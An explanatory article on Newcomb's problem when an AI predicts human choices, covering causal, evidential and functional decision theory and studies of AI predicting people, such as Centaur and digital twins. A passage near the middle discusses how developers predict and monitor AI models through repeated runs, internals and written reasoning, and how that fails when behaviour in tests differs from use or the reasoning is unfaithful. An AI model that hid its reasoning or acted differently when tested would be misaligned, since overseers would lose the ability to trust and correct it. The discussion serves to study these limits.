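# Superhuman AI as the predictor and humans in Newcomb's problem

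## What is Newcomb's problem, and what changes when a person faces an AI predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A predictor forecasts which of two options a person will take and sets the person's reward according to the forecast, and then the person chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick required only that the person have "enormous confidence" in the being's power to predict. Others have made the predictor a genie, an alien or God, and Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) included a mind-scanning supercomputer among the possibilities.

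Of these candidates, only the computer exists so far, and only in a weak form. AI systems already forecast what people will buy, write and click on. If such systems come to model people much better than people can model the systems, a person may often be in the same position as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, where a machine has forecast her choice and acted on the forecast before she makes it. Whether being in this position, called the Newcomb role, gives her a reason to choose differently depends on a dispute that philosophers have not settled in more than fifty years.

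### The two arguments

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now. The person knows all this, including that the predictor is usually right.

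| | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the rows one column at a time. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way the person ends up $1,000 richer with both boxes, so she should take both.

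The expected-value argument starts from the predictor's track record. People who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million in it, and people who take both boxes nearly always find it empty. A person can therefore expect about a million from taking one box and about a thousand from taking both.

Nozick later read the letters about the puzzle sent to *Scientific American* and responded in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; most of the rest called the set-up impossible. Many of the one-boxers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this was too simple, because a two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000. She still thinks she chose well, since she believes that taking one box would have left her with nothing.

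### How accurate the predictor has to be

The expected-value argument needs far less accuracy than Nozick's story supplies. Write M for the large prize, k for the small one, and r for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast matches the choice. Take r to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. A one-boxer gets M whenever the forecast is right, which is worth rM on average. A two-boxer gets k for certain, and M on top of it whenever the forecast is wrong, which is worth k + (1 − r)M. One-boxing comes out ahead when

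rM > k + (1 − r)M

and collecting the terms in M gives

r > 1/2 + k/(2M).

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, a threshold that Neal (2026) derives in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. At that threshold, a predictor gets on average one more forecast right in 2,000 than a coin toss would. At an accuracy of 0.6, one-boxing is worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000. Nozick presumed that everybody would still take both boxes at 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would take only one.

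So the two arguments conflict long before the predictor becomes superhuman. Greater accuracy still matters, because the prizes in ordinary dealings are seldom a thousand to one. If M is ten times k, the threshold rises to 0.55. If M is three times k, it is two thirds. If M exceeds k by only a quarter, it is 0.9, and if M is no larger than k, no accuracy is enough. Greater accuracy also makes it harder for a person to think she is an exception. Neal points out that she may suspect she belongs to the tenth of humanity that a 90 percent accurate predictor gets wrong, but that this is hard to believe at 99.99 percent. The r in the formula has to be the probability she would assign to the predictor being right about her, given everything she knows about herself.

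A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose nine people in ten take one box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. It is right 90 percent of the time, but the opaque box is always full, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the predictor's accuracy is r₁ for one-boxers and r₂ for two-boxers, the condition for one-boxing becomes r₁ + r₂ > 1 + k/M, where k is the $1,000 and M is the prize in the opaque box. This predictor has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so it doesn't meet the condition. Determining whether an AI system puts people in the Newcomb role therefore requires both accuracies.

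### What each theory holds fixed

The two arguments belong to two general theories of choice, and a newer theory conflicts with both in some cases. Under all three, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected value. They differ over which parts of the world she should hold fixed when she imagines each act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything an act cannot causally affect. The opaque box is filled before she chooses, so the probability p that it contains the million is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth pM and two-boxing pM + k, so two-boxing is better for every value of p, as Minding Our Way's *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* shows. The predictor's accuracy r does not affect this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends two-boxing even against a predictor that is certain to be right,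 arguing that an act should be effective and not merely a sign of good fortune.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person should choose the act that would be the best news, holding fixed only what the act gives no information about. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so EDT recommends it above the threshold. In Gardner's column, Nozick described a case that is awkward for EDT. A young man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes death in the mid-thirties and also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The young man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career does not affect who his father is. Refined versions of EDT can avoid that kind of mistake, but the best-known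 ones do so in a way that also makes them recommend taking both boxes.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to secure both the million and the academic career. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would be best, given that anything else computing the same procedure will produce the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither sends the other a signal, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the two outputs would vary together because both processes compute the same function.

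Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case, such as when a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down the result. Coincidence does not count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

FDT holds fixed whatever does not depend on the output of the decision procedure. A good predictor contains a model of the person's procedure, so when she imagines taking one box, she imagines the forecast changing to match, and she takes one box. A gene contains no such model, so FDT holds it fixed, and Nozick's young man can go to graduate school. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) ranks the theories by how much of the imagined world they allow to change with the act, from EDT, which allows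 the most, through FDT to CDT, which allows the least.

The predictor's model need not be perfect for this to work. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it, much as a faulty calculator is still some guide to what a working one would show. A deeper problem is that logic determines a fixed procedure's output, so imagining a different output means imagining a contradiction. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from a contradiction, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. It is also hard to say when a machine is computing the same procedure as a person, because nobody has written the person's procedure down.

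Defenders of CDT usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that losing such a game does not count against a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for the choice it foresees, however the person arrives at it, and that anyone can qualify by predictably taking one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a follower of CDT may rationally cultivate a disposition to one-box before the forecast, since that helps to cause a favourable forecast, while still maintaining that one-boxing is a mistake once the contents of the boxes are fixed. This narrows the practical dispute considerably, because both camps can favour becoming the sort of person who takes one box, though they disagree about what to do after the predictor has left. The same disagreement arises in the variant with two transparent boxes, and in Parfit's hitchhiker,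 where a driver rescues a stranded person only if she expects him to pay her afterwards.

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put Newcomb's problem to English-speaking philosophers around the world. Of the 1,071 who answered, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2 percent one box, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists in the sample were much less divided, with 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still finds no consensus, and criticizes writers on both sides for declaring which theory gets the problem right without offering any formal reason.

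### Who reads whom

In much recent work on AI and prediction, the AI is the one being predicted. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, consider a customer who can pay to run an AI assistant in a sandbox to learn what it will do before she trusts it with her savings. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that receive the opponent's source code before play begins. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players without such access do best by defecting. It adds that programs can be transparent to one another "in a way humans cannot". The practical question in this literature is how an AI should choose, or how its designers should make it choose, when others can inspect it.

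When a person faces an AI predictor, the roles are in a sense those of the original problem. Neal requires the choosers in the standard problem to be human but lets the predictor be anything in the physical world. Arguments about choosers that are readable programs do not carry over unchanged to people, because a designer can fix and publish a program's decision rule, while a person has habits, moods and second thoughts and cannot hand over her source code even if she wants to. The AI has to model her from what she has said and done, or from what similar people have done. A forecast made by simulating her may depend on her choice in a way that a statistical forecast does not.

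In the thought experiment, the person knows the predictor's accuracy, r. Someone facing a real AI system cannot examine the predictor, so she has to take its accuracy on trust, and people may trust too readily. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports that telling participants an AI had predicted their choice led many of them to give up a guaranteed dollar, even though no algorithm had predicted anything.

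### Three things "the AI knows what you will do" can mean

Suppose a man works from home and could claim more hours than he works. His employer's AI system might observe him doing this by recording his screen as he enters eight hours for a five-hour day. It might infer from last month's logs that he padded his hours then. Or it might forecast a choice he has not yet made. Before offering him a contract, it estimates whether he would pad his hours if nobody checked, and it offers the better contract only if it predicts that he would be honest.

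Observing the man's act is ordinary monitoring and raises no puzzle. The system's knowledge depends on what he does, as the scribe's note depends on the calculator, so under all three theories he should take into account that he may be caught.

An inference from a record concerns something he can no longer change. Reporting honest hours today might be evidence that he was honest last month too, and so that the system rated last month's logs favorably, but it doesn't change those logs, just as playing baseball doesn't change a man's genes. Today's hours will, however, be part of the record the system uses for its next forecast, which gives even a follower of CDT a causal reason to be honest. Neal's conditions exclude this reason from Newcomb's problem because each person plays only once and has no later forecast to influence.

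The man is in the Newcomb role only because of the forecast. The better contract corresponds to the large prize and the padded hours to the small one. Once he has the contract and nobody checks, he has nothing to gain from honesty under CDT, but under FDT he should be honest if the forecast came from a good enough model of how he decides.

Predicting a choice is easily confused with observing it. One letter in Gardner's column claimed that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to one in which the human "moves first and openly", which would make one-boxing trivially correct. Nozick replied that anyone who draws such a parallel must explain why the original problem seems so much harder. FDT is one attempt at an explanation, since under FDT the choice and the prediction come from the same computation, while under CDT the parallel doesn't hold.

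Neal also argues that a person needs ample time to think after the boxes are filled, and so dismisses a proposal to build the predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Such a machine would come close to observing the decision, whereas a real forecast has to hold even if the person reconsiders for an afternoon. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to use that time to fool the predictor, by sincerely deciding on one box while it was examining them and changing their minds once it had gone. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor, since a good one would foresee the change of mind as well.

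## How well can machines predict a person, and people predict machines?

The predictors that researchers have built and tested are far less accurate than the one in Nozick's story, which would foresee even a change of mind. The size of the gap depends on the task, and it is much easier to forecast what people in general will do than what one person will. An insurer may know quite precisely how many of its customers will crash next year but have little idea which ones.

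Machine learning has the same difficulty. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the usual approach, in which a program trained on past choices takes a pair of options and returns the probability that someone drawn from the population would choose each. Two people who face the same options get the same forecast unless the program also has information that distinguishes them.

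### What Centaur predicts

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict many kinds of choice with one model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, into plain text. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn which of several slot machines pays best. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, and Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript. They trained it on nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

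A forecast's score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person then took, and a model's score is its average over all choices. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50/50 forecast between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

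This score is consistent with a range of values for the accuracy r. If every choice had two options and Centaur's probabilities were well calibrated (choices it rated 70 percent likely happened 70 percent of the time), an average score of 0.44 would fit any accuracy between about 68 and 84 percent. The accuracy would be at the low end if Centaur's predictions were certain for some choices and 50-50 for the rest, and at the high end if they were equally confident for every choice. Some of the experiments offered more than two options, so this range is only a rough guide.

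Centaur also predicted people well in experiments that were new to it, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.51 against the specialised model's 0.61 on a familiar planning task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and 0.42 against 0.98 on a task with three slot machines instead of two. Its training data included no logical reasoning tasks, and on those it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

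In all of these tests, though, Centaur is given a person's earlier choices in the same session and predicts their next one. Newcomb's predictor has to forecast a choice that the person has not yet faced. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out that a model can be good at predicting the next choice and bad at producing realistic behaviour by itself. It finds that Centaur's behaviour diverges systematically from human data when the model has to continue from its own earlier responses instead of a person's.

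Binz and colleagues had reported better results. In a slot-machine game, for instance, their simulated participants averaged 54.12 points and real ones 52.78. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) gives these results some support, because AI agents used Centaur's simulated participants to develop theories of choice that could generalise to real people. Simulations may be realistic enough for that purpose but still mispredict many individual choices.

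### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism is about whether Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental problem with instructions. In one test, described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they added the instruction "Please choose option A" to the multiple-choice questions. A model that understood its task would choose A every time. Ding compares Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers, which work unnoticed if the exam has the same quirks as the practice questions.

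Oh and Gobet (August 2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion with smaller models trained on the same data. They removed parts of the transcripts and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of it, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But when the researchers kept the layout and replaced what the participant had seen and been told with phrases like "some points", the models fell slightly below chance. So the models use the content of the task but rely little on the instructions, and they might well go wrong if the instructions changed while everything else looked the same.

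Other critics accept Centaur's accuracy but deny that it reveals much about the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition, and note that the same method could fit data from something that isn't human. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), they compare it to a reader finishing a story about somebody in an experiment. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models fit human choices on the planning task about as well as Centaur when given only information about the task's structure.

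A forecast can be right without explaining the person it predicts, so the lack of an explanation is no comfort to someone who worries about being predicted. Whether it explains her does matter under functional decision theory (FDT), where the question is whether the predictor computes what she computes. She may also be unable to find out why the machine made a given prediction about her. Reichman and colleagues show that turning an accurate predictor into one of a chosen, interpretable form can be computationally intractable.

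Oh and Gobet's models also give some idea of how much better prediction could get. The fourteen models have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. The eight models that were easiest to compare differed by only 0.028 in average score, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet take this plateau as an estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the randomness in people's choices. They acknowledge that the training method could be limiting the scores instead.

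On unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models differed by 0.244, and the larger ones were clearly better. If this pattern holds, more capable AI will mostly extend prediction to new situations and add less where prediction already works.

More capable AI is also not necessarily better at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. "Base" models, which have only learned to continue text, improved from one generation to the next. The further training that turns them into assistants made them worse at predicting people, and this loss, though small, grew from an effect size of 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz, Akata and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people often rely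 on heuristics and make mistakes. Extra training can also help, as with Centaur, which beat its base model on new tasks by 0.28. A company that wanted to predict its customers would therefore do better to train a model for that purpose than to ask its chatbot.

### Predicting one particular person

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to answer or choose as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each person had answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and the researchers gave a language model all of that person's answers as context. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. For comparison, they also ran the model with only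 14 demographic facts about each person and, separately, with no personal information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy score | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twin's score of 0.748 measures how close its answers are to the person's, so it doesn't mean the twin is right three times in four. Peng and colleagues divide the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833 despite being wrong. A twin that missed by one point half the time and by two points the other half would score 0.75 without ever being right. The score equals a hit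 rate only when a question has two possible answers, so 0.748 can't serve as r.

The twins beat random answers by 0.119, and the model gets 0.105 of that without knowing anything about the person. Demographics add 0.012, and the person's nearly 500 other answers add 0.002, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the twins' accuracy is therefore like that of a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everyone in a population of one-boxers.

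The correlation is more informative here. For each outcome, it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. The full record noticeably improves the correlation, though Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.197 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

This correlation can be compared with the threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If a choice has two options and the forecasts are split between them in the same proportions as the choices, the correlation between forecast and choice equals r₁ + r₂ − 1. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when that quantity exceeds k/M. A correlation of 0.197 would be enough if the large prize were a little more than five times the small one. If the choices were evenly split, it would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.6. The twins did not face a Newcomb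 problem, so the calculation only illustrates how large the correlation is, but weak personal prediction could still matter when the large prize is much larger than the small one.

Twins do better at predicting how a group will answer on average. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from polling about ten people. They still found distortions at the group level: the twins relied on demographic stereotypes, behaved more rationally than people do, and varied less than people do.

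### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so we can hardly expect a predictor to match every answer. Park and colleagues allowed for this when they tested agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The participants answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart. As Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities*, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by how accurately the participant had reproduced their own answers. A result of 1 means that the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

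On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, agents built from interviews and survey answers scored 0.86. The claim that such agents are 86 percent accurate comes from this score, but their raw accuracy was lower. Agents given only demographic information scored 0.74. The agents built from interviews and survey answers scored 0.66 in economic games, which are closer to Newcomb's problem than opinion questions are.

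In the original tests of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, dividing by the retest benchmark raised the accuracy figure from 71.7 percent to 87.7 percent, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). This implies a benchmark of about 82 percent.

A predictor can achieve an r higher than the person's consistency. Suppose the man who works from home reports his hours honestly on a random 80 percent of days. His behavior on any two days then matches with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a system that always predicts honesty is right 80 percent of the time.

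But like a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everyone, this system gives him no Newcomb-type reason to be honest, because it never predicts a lapse. To do better, it would need information about what makes him lapse on a particular day. If that information isn't available before the choice, no amount of intelligence will help. The retest figures can't show how much human inconsistency is unpredictable in this way, because some people will have changed their minds during the two weeks.

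### Does more personal data help?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether an AI that had read everything a person ever wrote would predict her well. In the 2026 study of assistant training, Binz and colleagues gave models participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. Adding these details changed the models' fit by an effect size between −0.02 and 0.02. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices in the experiment, so the details could improve the fit only by adding information that those choices did not reveal.

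Wang and colleagues reconstructed twelve behavioural studies with digital twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about who differed from the average. They point out that shuffling all the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove the information about individuals. Newer models and richer personal records improved some measures, but not reliably.

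In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's social-media posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the errors. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often failed at the extremes, where an accurate forecast depends on information about the individual. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now several generations old.

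Kinzinger and Hartmann found the opposite with newer open models. The more survey answers a twin had, the better it predicted the person's answers to 183 questions the researchers had held back. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which asks the same households about work, family and money every year and has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. The best accuracy score was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590. By the same arithmetic as before, that correlation would correspond to r of about 0.8 in an evenly split choice between two options.

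The difference probably comes from what the twins had to predict. Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects such as luxury goods and storytelling, while the German questions came from the same survey as the answers the twins had already received. Someone's job and income reveal a lot about her other answers on work and money. If this explanation is right, an employer with years of a man's timesheets may predict his next one fairly well and still know little about how he would behave in a new situation.

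### Machine forecasters and human forecasters

None of these results shows that machines predict people better than people do. A superhuman predictor, in the relevant sense, would have to forecast a person's choices better than their spouse, colleagues or a careful stranger with the same information could. Peng and colleagues compared their twins with random answers and with models that knew less about the person. Di Cursi and colleagues used population averages and the models' default answers, and Park and colleagues used the participant's own second attempt. We don't know from these comparisons whether a friend would do better or worse than these systems.

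The Centaur study comes closest to a direct comparison. It included an experiment in which participants predicted the moves of either a human player or an artificial agent in four economic games. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur simulate the participants, it predicted the human players with 64 percent accuracy and the artificial agents with 35 percent, a pattern that mirrored the original human results. Because Centaur was trained to imitate people, including people trying to predict others, this match shows that it imitated them successfully, but isn't evidence that it can predict better than they do.

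### How well people predict machines

In the same experiment, human participants found the artificial agents harder to predict than other humans, although the researchers had matched the statistics of the two. A plausible reason is that people predict others by guessing their motives, which fails when the other player has no human motives. These were simple agents in laboratory games, so the result may not apply to a modern language model, which at least writes like a person.

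Experts have trouble predicting language models too. When Peng and colleagues asked human experts to predict how the digital twins would behave, they generally failed. Imagining what a person would do may also be getting less useful for predicting AI assistants, if training keeps moving their responses away from human ones as it did in the Qwen models.

Asking an AI system what it would do may not reliably predict its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares what language models report about themselves with what they do on tasks measuring traits such as sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questions and the tasks were in separate sessions, much of the agreement disappeared. On the implicit-bias task, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was −0.66, meaning they tended to move in opposite directions. Giving a model a persona often made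 its self-descriptions more distinctive and more stable, but did not make any model's behaviour match them.

Developers have better ways to predict a model than asking it what it would do. They can run it thousands of times from the same starting point, then change one word of the situation and run it again. Nobody can return a person to the state she was in before she decided. The model's outputs vary even when the prompt is identical, but enough runs show how often each one occurs. Developers can also examine the numbers inside the model as it computes, though these are hard to interpret.

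These methods can all fail in use. The test situations may differ from the real ones in ways that change the model's behaviour, and a rare action may not appear in any practical number of runs. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this helps developers only if it reflects what actually produces the answer. If the written reasoning becomes shorter or less faithful, developers lose a source of warning that repeated runs can't fully replace, because a run shows what the model did but not why.

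### Where machines have the advantage today

So far, the predictor's advantage comes more from access to data and the model than from insight. The man who works from home cannot inspect his employer's system, test it on hypothetical timesheets or find out what data it has about him. The employer has his records and can run the model as often as it likes. This gives the employer an edge even if the model is a mediocre predictor, and the German results suggest that it may be better than that on familiar matters.

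The developers of an AI system can copy it, rerun it and look inside it, while the system can't do any of these things to them. Ordinary users have no such advantage over the system, so whether people can predict an AI depends heavily on who is predicting.

A machine with superhuman ability to predict one person's choice in a new situation, with something real at stake, is still hypothetical. Most of the twin studies predict answers to questions, where the person has nothing at stake. Centaur's training data contain real choices but, as Oh and Gobet point out, do not follow any individual from one experiment to another. The data therefore can't be used to test how well a machine could predict a person in one kind of situation after observing her in another.

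## Does a prediction learned from other people's data depend on your own choice?

Most machine predictors learn about people in general before they forecast what one person will do. Their forecasts can match that person's choice without depending on it, so functional decision theory (FDT) can recommend one-boxing with one predictor and two-boxing with another that is equally accurate.

### Two predictors that are right 70 percent of the time

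Suppose a predictor bases its forecast only on whether a person took a course in decision theory. Half of all people took the course and half did not. In one group, 70 percent of people take only the opaque box, and in the other group, 70 percent take both boxes. The predictor forecasts the more common choice in a person's group, so it correctly predicts 70 percent of one-boxers and 70 percent of two-boxers.

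The person knows all this, and she knows whether she took the course, but she has no idea which group favours one box. Her own choice is then a clue. If she takes one box and thinks she is typical of her group, she should be 70 percent confident that hers is the one-boxing group and that the million is there. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore gives the usual sums:

One box: 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000

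Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $301,000

FDT, by contrast, holds the forecast fixed, because nothing she concludes now can change whether she took a course years ago. Before she chooses, the box is as likely to be full as empty, so taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both, $501,000. FDT therefore recommends taking both, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

Her ignorance is essential to the example. If she took the course and then learned that people who took it mostly take both boxes, she would know that the opaque box was empty, and EDT would also recommend taking both. Neal makes this point about a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She knew how philosophy students choose, so she could work out beforehand that it was empty, although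 the story is supposed to make her look foolish.

The predictor could instead use a faithful simulation of the person's deliberation in place of the course record. The accuracy stays at 70 percent if the simulation always matches her choice but a careless assistant fills three boxes in ten wrongly. Under FDT, when she imagines taking one box, she also imagines the simulation doing the same, so the box is full unless the assistant made a mistake. Taking one box is then worth $700,000 under FDT, and taking both is worth $301,000. With no assistant and a simulation that is right 99 percent of the time, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

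| How a predictor with 70 percent accuracy works | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the course; she doesn't know which group favours one box | One box | Both boxes |
| Looks up the course; she knows which group favours one box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Simulates her deliberation | One box | One box |

In the course case, the predictor learned its rule from other people, some of whom may have reasoned exactly as she does. Suppose that 70 in every 100 people who took the course take both boxes, and that 25 of those 70 use her decision procedure. If that procedure led them to take one box instead, 55 in 100 would take one box, and the predictor would have learned to fill the box for everybody who took the course. Her choice can't change her course record, but under FDT it might change what the predictor learned to infer from it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT form successful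 voting coalitions, presumably by this sort of reasoning.

With 15 such people instead of 25, neither the majority nor the forecast would change. So a prediction learned from other people's data can depend on a person's choice, but only if enough of those people decide as she does. That seems unlikely for most choices, since people who make the same choice often reach it through different reasoning.

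### Why Neal takes both boxes from a statistical predictor

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers seldom ask how the predictor works. He argues that somebody with enough money and few scruples could build a statistical one today. It would sort people into categories, record how often each category takes one box, and use those rates to predict what each new person will do. Collecting the data would require deceiving the early participants, because they must believe that the predictor is already accurate.

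The predictor would also need to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a category where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a category where 55 percent do. A predictor that always forecasts each category's more common choice is right about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 14 percent of the larger category, it is right about 77 percent of each. Neal also cites an experiment in which Shafir and Tversky (1992) told participants that a program had predicted their choices. The program didn't exist, but the researchers later found that a simple rule applied to the participants' earlier answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Neal says this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40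 people they tested it on.

Neal thinks a person should take both boxes against such a predictor. To persuade one-boxers, he describes an impersonal version of the problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and otherwise leaves all the opaque boxes empty. A person who sees herself as typical takes her own choice as evidence of what the majority does, so EDT still recommends one box. But either everyone finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

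The course case combines two such populations. Everybody in the one-boxing group finds the million and nobody in the other group does, but within each group the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. One-boxers are richer on average across the whole population only because more of them belong to the group that finds the million, and switching to one box doesn't move anyone into that group.

This seems a strong argument against one-boxing here, though it hasn't convinced everyone. Pollock argued that a person who would take both boxes after learning which group she was in should also take both without learning it. Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that these are different problems, because her choice is evidence about the box only before she learns her group. Neal answers that one-boxers lose sight of the causes because there are so many. In a town of Norwegians and Italians, the link between a person's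 choice and the forecast might run through religion, family or the books people read. It is hard to picture all of these at once, but taking both boxes is better whichever is responsible.

### The tickle defence

Some followers of EDT also take both boxes, for a reason involving self-knowledge. The argument comes from the smoking lesion problem, which is similar to Nozick's story about the scholar and the gene. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. EDT seems to advise against smoking, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

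The "tickle" defence is that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. Once a woman has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, so EDT permits smoking. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that detects people's first inclinations. Someone who notices that she is inclined to take both boxes can infer that the opaque box is probably empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind won't make it any more likely to be full.

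The defence works only if she can notice whatever links her choice to the forecast. But a common cause might affect how she reasons, and so which decision theory she follows. Eells dismissed this possibility, arguing that rational people would all use the correct decision rule. Neal finds that hard to accept because careful people have disagreed about that rule for decades. Ahmed makes a similar point about two people who share a mechanism of deliberation. Neither can learn what it will lead her to choose by examining her desires, because she finds out only by deciding.

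This limits how much the defence can help against a superhuman predictor. A person who knows herself as well as the predictor does can work out the forecast, so her choice adds no evidence about it. But a predictor that models her better than she models herself uses facts she can't see, so her choice will still be partly correlated with the forecast after she introspects. The defence hardly helps against a faithful simulation, because the forecast matches her final decision rather than her first inclination.

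### When the person may be the simulation

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require such a simulation. A person's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces while she is thinking, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and no set of categories will capture such events. Present technology is nowhere near simulating a person in this detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

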